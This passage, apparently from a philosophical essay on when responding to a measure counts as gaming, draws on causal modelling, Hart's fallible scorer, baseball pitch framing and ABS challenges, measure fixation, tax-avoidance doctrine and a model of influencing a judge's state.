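Defenders of causal modelling have a good reply to part of this. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) propose putting a constituted variable and its constituents in separate models connected by an alignment. Their first example is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. In one model the cause of pecking is the exact shade, and in the other it is the broad colour. The alignment maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. It is causally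 consistent if changing the shade and then translating the effect gives the same result as translating the change and then making it in the simpler model. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade, but this is not a problem, because variables need to be independently changeable only within each model.

Woodward takes a similar position on variables at different levels. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, allows that a property can have causal powers of its own even though lower-level properties fix it, provided it is not identical to them. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, rejects the requirement that an intervention on an upper-level variable leave the lower level unchanged.

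These proposals allow constituted outcomes into causal models. A promotion can cause a woman to be eligible, and her eligibility can cause her to buy a house. In Mossé and colleagues' terms, her income and debts belong in the lower model, her eligibility belongs in the upper one, and the lender's rule aligns the two. But her eligibility and her passing the rule are still a single variable in the upper model. We could give the target its own model, but the alignment would then map every value to itself, and we still couldn't change the score without changing the target. Separate models help when one thing makes up another, but the causal test of gaming requires two things at the same level.

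The proposal does better with ranks. Mossé and colleagues allow an alignment to depend on how features are distributed in the population. They compare this to a computer's virtual memory, which is an abstraction of its physical memory even though the mapping between the two depends on how the physical memory is laid out. Likewise, a runner's time determines her place in a race only given the other runners' times. If she alone trains harder, we can hold the mapping fixed and work out the effect on her place, but if the organisers announce a prize and everyone trains harder, the mapping changes. Mossé and colleagues similarly contrast small experiments, where one can often ignore such changes, with sweeping changes of policy. Publishing a scoring rule is usually closer to a change of policy.

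Causal consistency also distinguishes Ana from Ben again. Both raised their admissions scores by 0.25, but Ben will probably do better in class than before and Ana won't. The effect of raising the score depends on how someone raises it, so the score is a poor high-level cause of performance in class. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* makes this point about total cholesterol, which combines types with different effects on the heart. An instruction to raise the total is ambiguous unless it specifies which type.

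So a school that looks at what happens after admission can still tell the two applicants apart. But Ana has gamed the score only if the school also cares about performance in class, in which case the score was never its whole target. If it cares only about the score, Ana and Ben have served its target equally well, even though their prospects differ.

### When the score only predicts the verdict

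The collapse occurs only if the score and the target are identical, so a constituted target alone doesn't produce it. Suppose a fixed rule constitutes a verdict, m(X), and the institution predicts that verdict with a different function, f. Miller and colleagues' framework covers this case. They discuss earlier work in which a "qualification function" determines a person's true quality from her features, and they treat it as a causal model in which the target has no noise. The mathematics doesn't require this function to describe a hidden trait, so it could be a list of graduation requirements.

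Suppose a high school requires 24 credits for graduation, and a charity gives scholarships to students whom a statistical model expects to graduate. The model uses credits so far and membership of school clubs, because club members have graduated more often in the past. A student joins three clubs, and her predicted chance of graduating rises from 0.6 to 0.7. If clubs carry no credits and don't affect her work, she is no closer to graduating, so she has gamed the prediction. A classmate who retakes a course that he failed raises his prediction and also gets closer to 24 credits. Graduation consists in meeting the school's requirements, yet the causal test works as well here as it did for reading ability. (A reward model, which predicts the ratings that people will give, is also separate from the ratings themselves.)

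Extending the derivation shows how much room there is for gaming. Let the verdict m be a number on the same scale as the prediction f, and let the error be f − m. Under the same conditions as before, a person's prediction rises by at least what she spends, so her verdict rises by at least that amount minus any growth in the error. If the prediction is never wrong by more than δ, the error can grow by at most 2δ, and anyone who spends more than 2δ must improve her verdict. With a maximum error of 0.05, for example, someone who spends 0.15 raises her verdict by at least 0.05. This requires the prediction to be accurate for people after they respond. A model that was accurate on last year's students may be far off for students who join clubs to influence it.

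As δ shrinks to zero, the possibility of gaming disappears, but the prediction and the verdict may still be different things. Suppose a regulator defines who is eligible for a subsidised loan, and a bank's software reproduces the regulator's rule exactly. The software's accuracy prevents gaming, because no applicant can raise the score without becoming more eligible. If the bank buys less accurate software next month, gaming will be possible, because the score will no longer match the regulator's unchanged rule.

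A bank that treats its own current rule as its target, by contrast, changes the target whenever it revises the rule. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants pass the old rule and only 40 would pass a stricter new one. After people respond to the new rule, 45 pass. I(f) for the new rule is +5 percentage points, because it compares people before and after they respond, with the target's equation held fixed. Yet eligibility has fallen from 60% to 45%. The stricter rule lowered it by 20 points, and people's responses recovered only five of them. The regulator could make the same comparison for its fixed rule and find out whether the bank's new software had led more people to qualify. The bank has no common standard for comparing its two rules unless it goes back to the old one or finds another target, such as repayment.

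Without such a standard, even the size of an improvement means little. If Ana's school multiplies its scores by ten, she puts in ten times the effort in the model, because her score is also her reward. She now adds 5 to her books, and her score rises by 25. If the score is the target, changing the scale has made her improvement a hundred times as large, even though her reading ability still hasn't improved.

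## Can a scorer be wrong about a score that only the scorer can give?

A lender that takes its own rule as its target has nothing to check the rule's results against. A scorer can seem to be in the same position. If only he can add a run and nobody can overrule him, the score appears to be whatever he writes down. A player who gets him to write down more runs would then have scored more.

In "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a scorer can be wrong even when his rulings are final. He describes a game that people first play without a scorer, applying the scoring rule themselves and mostly agreeing on the score. Then they appoint a scorer and make his rulings final, so nothing the players say about the score affects the result. But the scoring rule is the same as before, and the scorer has a duty to apply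 it as well as he can. If he is drunk or makes an honest mistake, he may record a run when the batsman never moved. The run still counts, even though he was wrong to record it.

Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In that game it makes no sense to ask whether the scorer is fallible, because there is nothing for him to get right or wrong.

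The two games also differ in what a player is doing when she says "that was a run". In the ordinary game she is applying the same rule as the scorer, but without his authority. If he disagrees, his ruling determines the result, though she may have been right. In scorer's discretion she can only be predicting what he will say, so if he says something else, she was wrong.

*Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner 2011) sets out several senses of "discretion" distinguished by Hart's well-known critic Ronald Dworkin. In one sense, an official has discretion if nobody can review and reverse his decision. In a stronger sense, he has it if the relevant authority has set no standard for the decision. A lieutenant who orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol has set a standard, even if nobody will check the sergeant's choice. If the lieutenant tells him to take any five men,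 the sergeant can't pick the wrong five.

### Is the law what the courts say it is?

Hart used the scorer to answer sceptics who hold that the law is whatever the courts say it is. He found the most interesting version of this view in Bishop Hoadly's remark that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the real lawgiver. A supreme court has the last word, and critics who say that it decided a case wrongly don't change anyone's rights or duties. The distinction between having the last word and always being right can therefore seem pedantic.

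Hart replies that this confuses an ordinary game with scorer's discretion. Like a new scorer, a new judge isn't free to disregard the standards already in place, such as the rule that Acts of Parliament are law. A constitution could make the law whatever the supreme court thinks fit, but actual constitutions don't.

The sceptic can build a good answer from Hart's own concessions. Hart accepts that rules have an "open texture": they are clear in central cases and unsettled at the edges. A rule that bans vehicles from a park certainly bans cars, but its makers may never have thought about electric toy cars, and a court deciding about them is making a choice. Hart also says that the standards for judges exist only while most judges accept and use them. If scorers abandoned the scoring rule and the players went along with it, the game would become one of scorer's discretion. So the sceptic can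 say that officials still make the score, though collectively, and that a scorer is "wrong" only in the sense that other scorers would have ruled differently.

How much Hart supports this answer depends on how we read him. Dworkin and many others read him as saying that a social rule exists when people regularly behave in a certain way and criticise those who don't. Adams (2021), in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, argues that Hart can't have held this theory, because he insisted on distinguishing whether a legal rule is valid from whether people follow it.

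Even on the reading most favourable to the sceptic, where the standard is whatever scorers generally accept, a single scorer can be wrong about a particular score, because he can't change what the others accept by himself. Gaming is therefore possible, since a player who fools one scorer gets a run without doing what the standard requires. To change the standard itself, a player would have to permanently change the minds of nearly all the scorers.

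### When is a pitch a strike?

In baseball, an umpire calls each pitch that the batter lets go by a strike or a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls send him to first base. The official rules, quoted in Tallarita's *Calling Balls and Strikes* (2026), define the strike zone as the area over home plate between the hollow beneath the batter's kneecap and a line halfway between the top of his shoulders and the top of his uniform pants. If he doesn't swing, the pitch is a strike when any part of the ball passes through any part of the zone.

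But the rulebook also defines a strike as a legal pitch "when so called by the umpire". Its definition of a ball, a pitch that misses the zone and that the batter doesn't swing at, doesn't mention a call. Taken literally, these definitions make a pitch through the zone neither a strike nor a ball if the umpire calls it a ball. The official count has no such gap, because the batter goes to first base once the umpire has *called* four balls. An official strike, like loan eligibility, is therefore a conferred status, but the umpire who confers it has a rule to follow.

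The same distinction is more explicit in cricket. Lenta and Beck (2006), in *A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence*, explain that a batsman may in fact be out, yet the umpire must rule him not out if the fielding side doesn't appeal. The laws also refer to the umpire's state of mind, since he must rule not out if he has any doubt. Suppose he is certain that the batsman is out either caught or "leg before wicket" (the batsman's leg stopped a ball that would have hit the stumps), but he can't say which because he isn't sure whether the ball touched the bat first. Under the laws as written, he has to let the batsman stay. If he gave him out anyway, he would be breaking a rule about his own certainty, so a judge can get a decision wrong even when the standard refers to what he thinks.

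In an old story about three umpires, the first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Bill Klem, a famous umpire of the early twentieth century, supposedly gave the third answer to a batter who was impatient for a call. The literary theorist Stanley Fish liked to repeat it and, as Tallarita reads him, took it to mean that the people with official power determine what counts as true.

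J. S. Russell's paper "The Concept of a Call in Baseball" (1997) offers a more modest version of the third umpire's view. On Tallarita's account, Russell treats calls as performative utterances, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for words that do something instead of describing it. "I promise" makes a promise, and "strike" adds a strike to the count. But calls, as Russell understands them, can still be bound by rules or principles. This is compatible with what Hart says about scorers. A jury's guilty verdict makes the defendant a convict even if he didn't commit the crime.

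The disagreement came up again over a 2010 call at first base. The umpire Jim Joyce ruled a runner safe with two out in the ninth inning, which denied the pitcher Armando Galarraga a perfect game (one in which no opposing batter reaches base). Most commentators said that Joyce had made a mistake. *Why Jim Joyce Wasn't Wrong* (2015) objects that this assumes the runner was safe or out whatever the umpire said. The paper compares the case to a question in Plato's *Euthyphro*, whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Hart's distinction lets us accept part of each view. Joyce's ruling settled that Galarraga had not officially pitched a perfect game, but the ruling was wrong if the ball reached the base before the runner did.

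### The written zone and the umpires' zone

The standard an umpire has to meet is harder to identify. According to Piacente (2017), in *What Do Umpires Do Exactly?*, the strikes umpires call rarely match the rulebook definition. Baseball has redefined the strike zone twelve times since 1876, yet batting averages have stayed much the same, most often around .260. Piacente thinks this suggests that umpires follow some rule other than the written one. The batting averages are weak evidence, since pitchers and batters also adapt, but the mismatch between the rule and the calls is hard to dispute.

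Russell, in a later paper influenced by Dworkin, says that umpires should interpret the rules according to principles of fair play and sportsmanship, which would justify some of the freedom they take with the strike zone. Piacente objects that these principles need interpreting too, since an umpire who is unsure how loosely to read the rule can be just as unsure about "fair play". Tallarita attributes the gap between rule and practice to a shared understanding of how people ought to play the game, rather than to accident or poor eyesight, and thinks that calls can be good or bad by that understanding.

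Suppose every umpire calls a strike when a pitch passes an inch below the written zone. Those calls are wrong by the rulebook but right by the umpires' shared practice. Now suppose a pitch passes three inches below the zone, where umpires normally call a ball, and the catcher handles it so well that one umpire calls a strike. That call is wrong by both the rulebook and the shared practice.

### What the catcher's glove changes

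*The Baseball Playoffs are Here. Which Catchers Just Lost Their Secret Weapon?* (Porat-Gibsh, 2026) describes "framing", in which a catcher receives a pitch just outside the strike zone and moves his glove slightly to make the pitch look like a strike. The ball has already crossed the plate by the time he catches it, so moving the glove can't change where it crossed.

If the target is a pitch through the zone, framing clearly counts as gaming under the causal test, because it improves the call without changing the pitch. If the target is the official strike, the same test counts framing as improvement, because the catcher has produced a strike. But here, unlike with a lender's own rule, the score can fail to match the standard. Verducci reports in *Eight Early Effects of ABS On MLB* that early in the 2026 season, umpires had called strikes on 861 pitches that were outside the zone.

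A catcher's good glove work can also keep an umpire from missing a real strike. The causal test counts this as gaming too, because it improves the call without improving the pitch. That seems wrong, since the catcher has made the call more accurate. Comparing the change in the score with the change in the target doesn't distinguish correcting a judge's error from causing one. To distinguish them, we also need to know whether the score would have been right without the catcher's influence.

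Analysts generally estimate the value of framing by comparing the calls a catcher gets with the calls similar pitches usually get, then converting the extra strikes into runs. If umpires normally call 40 strikes on 100 pitches to a certain spot, but call 50 when a particular catcher receives them, he has gained ten strikes. FanSided's *MLB's ABS system is exposing which catchers actually know the strike zone* values such strikes at roughly eight runs per 100 when they fall outside the zone and the batter doesn't contest them, though it doesn't show how it arrived at this figure. At that rate, the catcher's ten strikes would be worth about 0.8 runs.

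Framing totals over a few weeks are small. Sports Illustrated's *Nationals Catchers Give Bizarre Reasoning for Their Struggles With ABS Challenges* (2026) cites figures from the statistics site Baseball Savant for late April. Drew Millas of the Washington Nationals had gained two runs from framing, ranking 11th among major league catchers, and his teammate Keibert Ruiz had gained one, ranking 16th. At FanSided's rate, two runs would take 25 extra strikes. Such a total can include both strikes a catcher stole and strikes he saved.

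### Appeals to a machine

In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting batters, catchers and pitchers challenge an umpire's call on a pitch. Cameras track the ball, and the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) compares its path with a zone whose top and bottom depend on the batter's height. Each team gets two challenges a game and keeps any that succeed, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*.

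According to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, players made 10,557 challenges over the season and won 5,686 of them, or 54%. Catchers, who have the best view, won 59% of theirs, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

Players challenge only the calls they have reason to doubt, so these figures don't mean that umpires get half their calls wrong. Three weeks into the season, by CBS Sports' count, players had challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls, again succeeding 54% of the time. The system had therefore reversed about 1.4% of all such calls. Of the 861 wrongly called strikes in Verducci's count, batters' challenges had overturned 167, or 19%. The other 694 stood and were as final as any correct call, like Hart's mistaken but official runs.

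The machine's standard differs slightly from that of the rulebook, which defines the zone by the batter's kneecaps, shoulders and uniform. The machine also measures more finely than any umpire can see. J. T. Realmuto, the Philadelphia catcher, told reporters that umpires dislike it when the system overturns them by less than a tenth of an inch. A reversal that small is weak evidence that the umpire misread the rulebook zone. The machine's rulings are now final, but they can still be wrong, for instance if a camera misplaces the ball. Hart made the general point that appeals have to end somewhere, and that whoever hears the last one may also make mistakes.

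Framing seems to have lost some, but not most, of its value. Verducci reports that the San Francisco Giants' catchers, who stole more strikes than any other team's in 2025, stole them at a 7% lower rate early in 2026. That is one team over a short period, while the 19% figure covers the whole league. But the 19% figure probably understates the loss in runs, because teams can't challenge again after failing twice, which gives batters a reason to save their challenges for the calls that matter most.

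A. J. Hinch, who manages the Detroit Tigers, told Verducci that framing now influences the other team's decision whether to challenge, as well as the umpire's call. Framing sometimes fools the catcher too. "If I catch it good, I think it's a strike sometimes," Ruiz said, explaining why the Nationals had won only 14 of their first 31 challenges in the field.

Baseball Savant now also credits catchers with the runs they gain from challenges, according to Sports Illustrated's *Braves Have an Opportunity to Build a Competitive Advantage* (2026). A catcher can therefore earn runs by getting a strike called on a pitch that missed the zone, or by appealing when the umpire calls a real strike a ball. The two strikes look the same on the scoreboard. We can call the first a stolen strike only because the zone and the record of where the ball went are independent of the umpire's call.

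### If the scorer answers to no rule

An institution's verdict can therefore be final and still be gamed, if the judge has a standard to meet. The verdict can be wrong by that standard even if the standard is vague and exists only because officials keep to it.

In a real game of scorer's discretion, no rule determines what score a player should get. Suppose one player tells the scorer a joke and she gives him three points. Another slips her fifty dollars and also gets three points. Neither score is mistaken, because neither player failed to satisfy a rule, and the causal test counts both as improvement. Yet most people would object to the fifty dollars and not to the joke. Dworkin allowed for such objections. Shiner notes that, for Dworkin, even a sergeant who may pick any five men is subject to standards of rationality, fairness and effectiveness. If the sergeant picks the five who paid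 him, we can criticise how he chose, although he hasn't chosen the wrong men. This leaves open what is wrong with paying for a score if the score is correct.

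## What else can make it gaming when no true value lies behind the score?

Perhaps we should stop calling such conduct gaming. Peter Dahler-Larsen, a Danish political scientist who studies how governments measure public services such as schools and hospitals, makes an argument that points this way. When a service responds perversely to an indicator, researchers usually speak of "unintended consequences". In *Constitutive Effects of Performance Indicators*, Dahler-Larsen (2014) objects that this phrase depends on identifying somebody's intentions and on assumptions about validity, both of which he considers shaky. He prefers the term "constitutive effects". In *The Evaluation Society*, Dahler-Larsen (2015) explains the idea that an evaluation helps to constitute its object as well as describing it.

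### Trivial and advanced measure fixation

The 2014 argument relies on a distinction between trivial and advanced measure fixation. Dahler-Larsen (2008) seems to have drawn the same distinction earlier, in *Konsekvenser af indikatorer* ("Consequences of Indicators"), but without the label "trivial". Fixation is trivial when people pursue an easily measured number that is a poor guide to good work. In communist Poland, for example, the authorities judged the furniture industry by how many tonnes it produced, and Polish furniture became the heaviest in the world. The problem is easy to identify because a chair's quality depends on more than its weight.

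Fixation on an indicator is advanced when people treat it as the definition of quality. They stop discussing what good reading is, for example, because they have agreed on a test that defines it. Dahler-Larsen points out that if a municipality defines school quality as a high score on certain tests, it is hard to argue afterwards that the tests have low validity.

Dahler-Larsen also questions whose intentions count. Much of the literature draws on the economist Peter Smith's list of perverse responses, which he treated as problems for a principal supervising an agent. (The list uses "gaming" in a narrow sense, such as holding back this year so that a high score doesn't become next year's standard.) Anyone who uses the list takes the principal's side. In *Ingen kan sige sig fri* ("No One Is Exempt"), Dahler-Larsen asks why researchers should do that, when the intentions may be politically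 dubious and hard to trace, and the designers may not have understood what they were starting. *Constitutive effects as a social accomplishment* (2012) adds that the word "unintended" suggests good, rational intentions in the background and understates how much people disagree about testing.

An institution can also use a measure to justify itself. Denmark had a national indicator that awarded points for research publications. Dahler-Larsen notes that the system's success is self-fulfilling if we judge it by whether researchers earn more points over time. When the score itself is the target, almost any rule that people work at counts as encouraging improvement.

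These are good reasons to be careful with the word "unintended", but they don't show that we can do without the idea of gaming. When the municipality redefines school quality, it changes its own target but not how well the children read. A parent who complains that her son passed the tests but can't follow a recipe has a different target in mind, so the new definition doesn't resolve her complaint.

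Dahler-Larsen's own examples are also hard to describe without some standard. In one, a Danish hospital department had to send a patient's doctor a letter about the results within three days of an examination. Blood tests often took longer, so the department sent an empty letter by the deadline and a real one later. Dahler-Larsen says the first letter satisfied the quality system and the second served the purpose of such letters. We can see this without asking what the system's designers intended, because we know why a doctor needs test results.

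Dahler-Larsen admits that his alternative, the concept of constitutive effects, excludes almost nothing, so a researcher who looks for such effects will probably find some. The effects also aren't always bad. He cites research on hospital staff who manipulate records to make room for extra examinations when they are unsure what is wrong with a patient. He concludes that anyone who points out a constitutive effect has some idea of what is right and reasonable. So people who give up the word "gaming" still need a standard for judging which responses to a measure are objectionable.

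### Breaking the rules about how to get a score

Even in a game of scorer's discretion, the league may forbid players to bribe the scorer. That rule governs how a player may obtain points, not how many she deserves, so she can break it even if no score could ever be incorrect. Similarly, if a lender's rule applies to whatever income appears in its records, an applicant who forges a payslip satisfies that rule but plainly breaks the rule against forgery.

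Sport relies heavily on rules of this kind. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) discusses the track at the Tokyo Olympics, where rubber granules made the surface springy and helped athletes run faster. Engineers could have made it much springier, but World Athletics, the sport's governing body, sets limits for track surfaces. An athlete who beats the record time on a track outside those limits has still run that time, but she doesn't hold the record, because an official record is a time run under approved conditions. Similarly, when Nike tried to stage a marathon in under two hours, it positioned pacers to shield its runners from the wind. The fastest runner beat the existing record time, but the conditions ruled out an official record.

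This standard misses exploits that no rule forbids, and the Tokyo track is an example. The organisers wanted world records and spent a lot of money on a surface that came close to the limit. Hospitals have found lawful exploits that are harder to excuse. When English officials began to record how long emergency patients waited to meet a member of staff, some departments hired "hello nurses", who greeted new arrivals. In another English scheme, hospitals got extra money to shorten their waiting lists, which officials measured from a patient's first consultation to her admission. According to Dahler-Larsen, the hospitals shortened the lists by not giving people a first consultation. Researchers who agree to cite one another may not be breaking any rule either.

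Hardt and colleagues don't count breaking the rules as gaming. That seems too narrow, but equating gaming with rule-breaking would exclude the hello nurses, who broke no rule, and include innocent breaches, such as an applicant filling in her form in pencil.

An institution can respond to each exploit with a new rule. The English officials could have required the first member of staff to examine the patient. But they would have needed a reason to think a greeting wasn't enough, and they couldn't have found that reason in the old rule.

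### Defeating the purpose

The obvious reason is that the officials wanted patients to get medical attention sooner. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder used a standard of this kind in their 2007 study of how American law schools respond to published rankings. They defined gaming as manipulating rules and numbers in ways that are unrelated to the motive behind them, or even undermine it.

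This definition doesn't require a school to have a true rank. A true rank would be hard to find, because rankings help produce what they measure. As Dahler-Larsen says in discussing the study, the best students apply to the schools at the top, which makes it easier for those schools to look good. No school can safely ignore this, even if its staff think the rankings are unfair.

Law schools can lawfully raise their median test score, because the scores of students who transfer in their second year don't count. Suppose a school wants to admit five students with scores of 150, 152, 160, 162 and 164, whose median is 160. If the school asks the first two to start elsewhere and transfer a year later, the median of its entering class rises to 162, although it will eventually teach the same five people. An applicant who uses the median to judge how strong her classmates will be then learns less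 from it, even though the school hasn't lied or broken a rule.

Judges have had to develop this standard in more detail for tax law. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of a company that held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on them as a dividend. Instead she set up a second company and had the first one transfer the shares to it, in a form that met the statute's definition of a tax-free reorganisation. Within a week she dissolved the second company and took the shares. She then sold them for about $133,000 and reported a capital gain, which was taxed less.

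Each step fitted the words of the statute. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. But it held that this arrangement wasn't the kind of reorganisation the statute was meant to cover, because it had no business purpose and was only a way of getting the shares to Gregory.

The decision is a source of the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on her federal income tax, and she has a substantial purpose for it other than that effect. Suppose a woman pays $1,000 in fees to move money between companies she owns, ends up with the same investments, and claims a loss of $50,000. Her transaction fails both conditions, even if it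 complies with the wording of the code.

These conditions can't be the whole standard. Congress gives tax credits to people who invest in housing for low-income tenants. An investor may expect to lose money before tax and care only about the credit, but she hasn't gamed anything, because Congress created the credit to attract people like her. The code applies the two conditions only where the doctrine is relevant, and to decide that, a court has to ask what Congress was trying to achieve. The purpose of the law therefore matters more than whether the taxpayer had a purpose besides the tax benefit.

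Gregory's case also shows that a purpose can become part of the status an authority confers. If "reorganisation" in the statute means a reorganisation for business reasons, Gregory never carried one out, and the tax tribunal that first ruled for her was wrong, just as Hart's scorer can be. The causal test then applies as usual, because she made her transaction fit the statute's wording without making it a reorganisation in that sense.

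### Whose purpose?

The purpose standard works best when people agree on what a measure is for, but often they don't. Laufer and colleagues represent this disagreement with sets of states that a person might be in. P contains the states that pass the evaluation, I_e those that serve the evaluator's interests, and I_s those that serve society's. Most models of strategic behaviour assume that the evaluator wants what society wants. When I_e and I_s differ, the same conduct can serve the evaluator's purpose and defeat society's, or the reverse.

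Their main example is an elite law firm whose partners like to hire golfers because golf tends to go with a wealthy background. A talented student from a poorer family takes golf lessons, which some American law schools offer, talks easily about the game in her interview and gets the job. She has passed, and society gains a good lawyer in a good post, so her state is in P and I_s. But it isn't in I_e, because the firm wanted somebody who had grown up with golf.

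She has gamed the interview if we judge by the firm's purpose, but if we judge by society's, she has done nothing wrong. She may even have done some good, since Laufer and colleagues suggest that the lessons can be seen as pushing back against an unjust criterion. Another candidate, who has a weak record but grew up playing golf, gets a job by networking on the course, which serves the firm's purpose but not society's. A third, who has a weak record and has never played, passes by lying about her experience, which serves neither purpose.

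The evaluator can also defeat a score's purpose. Laufer and colleagues cite a study of 200 American colleges, which found that A's rose from 15% of all letter grades in 1960 to 43% in 2009. Students like high grades, and colleges benefit when graduates find good jobs and later donate. Nobody has deceived the college, which has the authority to award as many A's as it wishes. But employers can learn less from the grades about which students did best, and students may have less reason to work.

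It may also be unclear what the evaluator wants. Colleges that practise "holistic review" don't have to say exactly what they look for in applicants, which lets them favour the friends of trustees. An official statement of purpose isn't enough to tell what the evaluator wants. Dahler-Larsen remarks that the Danish Evaluation Institute denied on its website that it had a hidden agenda, and that an institute with a hidden agenda wouldn't have announced it there. He adds that we would need to know what someone would have done if the results had been different, or what their real motives were, to show that they are using an evaluation strategically.

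Laufer and colleagues hold that gaming may be justifiable if the evaluator didn't design the rules in good faith. That is probably right, but it means that calling something "gaming" doesn't by itself condemn it. We could say that the student gamed the firm's interview and was entitled to, or that she didn't game it because the firm's purpose doesn't deserve to count. The facts are the same either way, and we still have to say whose purpose we mean and whether it is a good one.

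The purpose standard does not apply when there is no purpose. In the game of scorer's discretion, the scorer may award points just because she feels like it. Neither the joke nor the fifty dollars then defeats any purpose of hers, but the fifty dollars still seems worse.

### Working on the judge instead of the thing judged

The bribe affects the scorer and not the player's performance. To make use of this, we can write a verdict as

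V = g(x, s)

where x is the thing judged and s is the state of the judge, such as how tired, well informed or drunk she is, and whether somebody has paid her. We then choose a reference state, s₀, and define the target as the verdict she would give to the same thing in that state:

Y = g(x, s₀)

This target is still a verdict, so it doesn't require a true value that exists apart from people's responses. But it isn't the same as the verdict the judge actually gives. We can change her state without changing what she is judging, so V can rise while Y stays the same, and the causal definition of gaming works again.

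Suppose a village fair gives a prize for the jam that its judge likes best. She gives a plain jar of jam five points. She likes lemon, so each spoonful of juice, up to three, adds a point. Each glass of wine that an entrant pours her adds two points because it makes her more generous. A heavy cold takes off two points because she can hardly taste anything. The reference state is no wine and no cold.

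| What the entrant does | Verdict (V) | Target (Y) | V − Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a spoonful of lemon juice | 5 → 6 | 5 → 5 + 1 = 6 | 0 → 0 |
| Pours the judge a glass of wine | 5 → 7 | 5 → 5 | 0 → 2 |
| Does both | 5 → 8 | 5 → 6 | 0 → 2 |
| Cures the judge's cold | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | −2 → 0 |

The lemon juice counts as an improvement, even though good jam here is just jam the judge would like. The wine counts as gaming. The entrant who uses both gains one point by improving her jam and two by influencing the judge.

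The last row is a problem for the simple definition. Curing a cold raises the verdict but not the target, so it counts as gaming, just as a catcher's honest glove work did when it kept the umpire from missing a real strike. As the last column shows, wine pushes the verdict above what the judge would have said in the reference state, while the cure brings it up to that level. We should therefore count a response as gaming only to the extent that it raises the verdict above the target, or further above it. Under this amendment, an entrant who tells the judge something true and relevant about the jam isn't gaming either, if being informed is part of the reference state.

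It also helps with the golf lessons. Suppose a reference partner, who has no prejudices, would give the talented student seven points, but the partner who interviews her takes off two because she doesn't play golf. The lessons raise her mark from five to seven. If the reference partner is indifferent to golf, the lessons have only cancelled an error, as the cure for the cold did.

In scorer's discretion, the fifty dollars is gaming if the reference state excludes bribes. But once the players accept such a reference state, they are no longer strictly playing scorer's discretion, because a score can now be wrong. The joke is harder to classify because it would belong to x at a comedy contest, where it is part of the performance, but to s at the jam contest, where it only puts the judge in a good mood. The organisers therefore have to say what they are judging as well as what state the judge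 should be in.

### Which conditions are normal?

Philosophers have asked a similar question about colour and value. Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts that we explain by people's responses under certain conditions. On a simple account of this kind, a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. A tomato may look black under a green lamp, but it is still red because it would look red in daylight.

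"Normal" can mean usual or favourable. The usual conditions for seeing colour are mostly favourable too, since people see colours well in ordinary daylight. A judge's usual state may not be favourable, though. If every judge at the fair drinks all afternoon, being drunk is usual, but it isn't a good state for tasting jam.

David Hume described favourable conditions in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). His ideal critic has good sense and a delicate palate or ear, has practised and made comparisons, and is free from prejudice. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste some wine. Both find it good, except that one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. The key is evidence that the men can taste what is in the wine, which supports choosing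 them as judges. It doesn't show that leather makes wine worse, or that their verdict corresponds to some further fact.

The philosopher Crispin Wright insisted that the conditions must have real content, so we can't define them as whatever conditions make people judge correctly. On that definition, people in the right conditions would be right about anything, including the number of stars, and we would learn nothing about what the truth depends on. The organisers of the fair therefore can't define an unbiased judge as one who gives the right verdict. They have to describe her state in terms that somebody could check without already knowing which jam should win, such as that she has drunk nothing since breakfast.

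Johnston also imagined a chameleon that is green in the dark but would turn red as soon as anyone switched on a light. If we carelessly define a thing's color as how it would look in good light, the chameleon counts as red, although its skin is now green. The fair could make a similar mistake. An entrant might say that she would have made better jam if she had known the judge would be sober. The target should be what a sober judge would say about the jam on the table, not the jam the entrant would have made for that judge. In a structural causal model, this means setting the judge's state to s₀ and keeping x at its actual value.

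A harder question is whether the judge's tastes are part of her state. Suppose a jam company advertises very sweet jam for ten years, and people come to prefer it. The same jam now deserves a higher mark if the reference judge is any sober, healthy person with the tastes of her time, but not if she has the tastes people had before the campaign. Philosophers face the same choice about colour when they ask whether grass would become red if everybody's eyes changed so that it looked red. Many would define colour by how we see now, so the grass would stay green. A fair that wants to know what its visitors will enjoy has more reason to use current tastes, but it then has to accept that a company can improve its jam by advertising.

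### Choosing the reference state and checking it

Somebody has to choose the reference state s₀, and people who disagree about an evaluation's purpose will often disagree about that choice. A sober, unhurried and well-informed partner may still prefer golfers. Learning golf makes the student a better candidate if the reference state is that partner as he is, but only corrects for his error if it is a partner without his prejudice. He would probably reject the second reference state, while Laufer and colleagues would have good reason to prefer it, because society has an interest in fair hiring.

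Reference conditions make moral disagreement more specific, but they don't avoid it. People may agree that a judge shouldn't take bribes even if they can't agree on what the contest is for. That agreement is enough to condemn the fifty-dollar bribe, even if the scorer has no aim.

Nobody can observe what score a drunk judge would have given if she had been sober. The organisers can give a second jar of the same jam to a sober judge who doesn't know who made it. If she gives it five points and the first judge gave it seven, the difference might be due to the wine, but two sober judges can also differ by two points. Comparing scores for many jars would give better evidence. If the first judge scores entrants who poured her wine two points higher on average than the second judge does, and scores everyone else the same, the wine is the likely explanation. This comparison could still mislead if,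 for example, the entrants who pour wine also make the style of jam the first judge likes.

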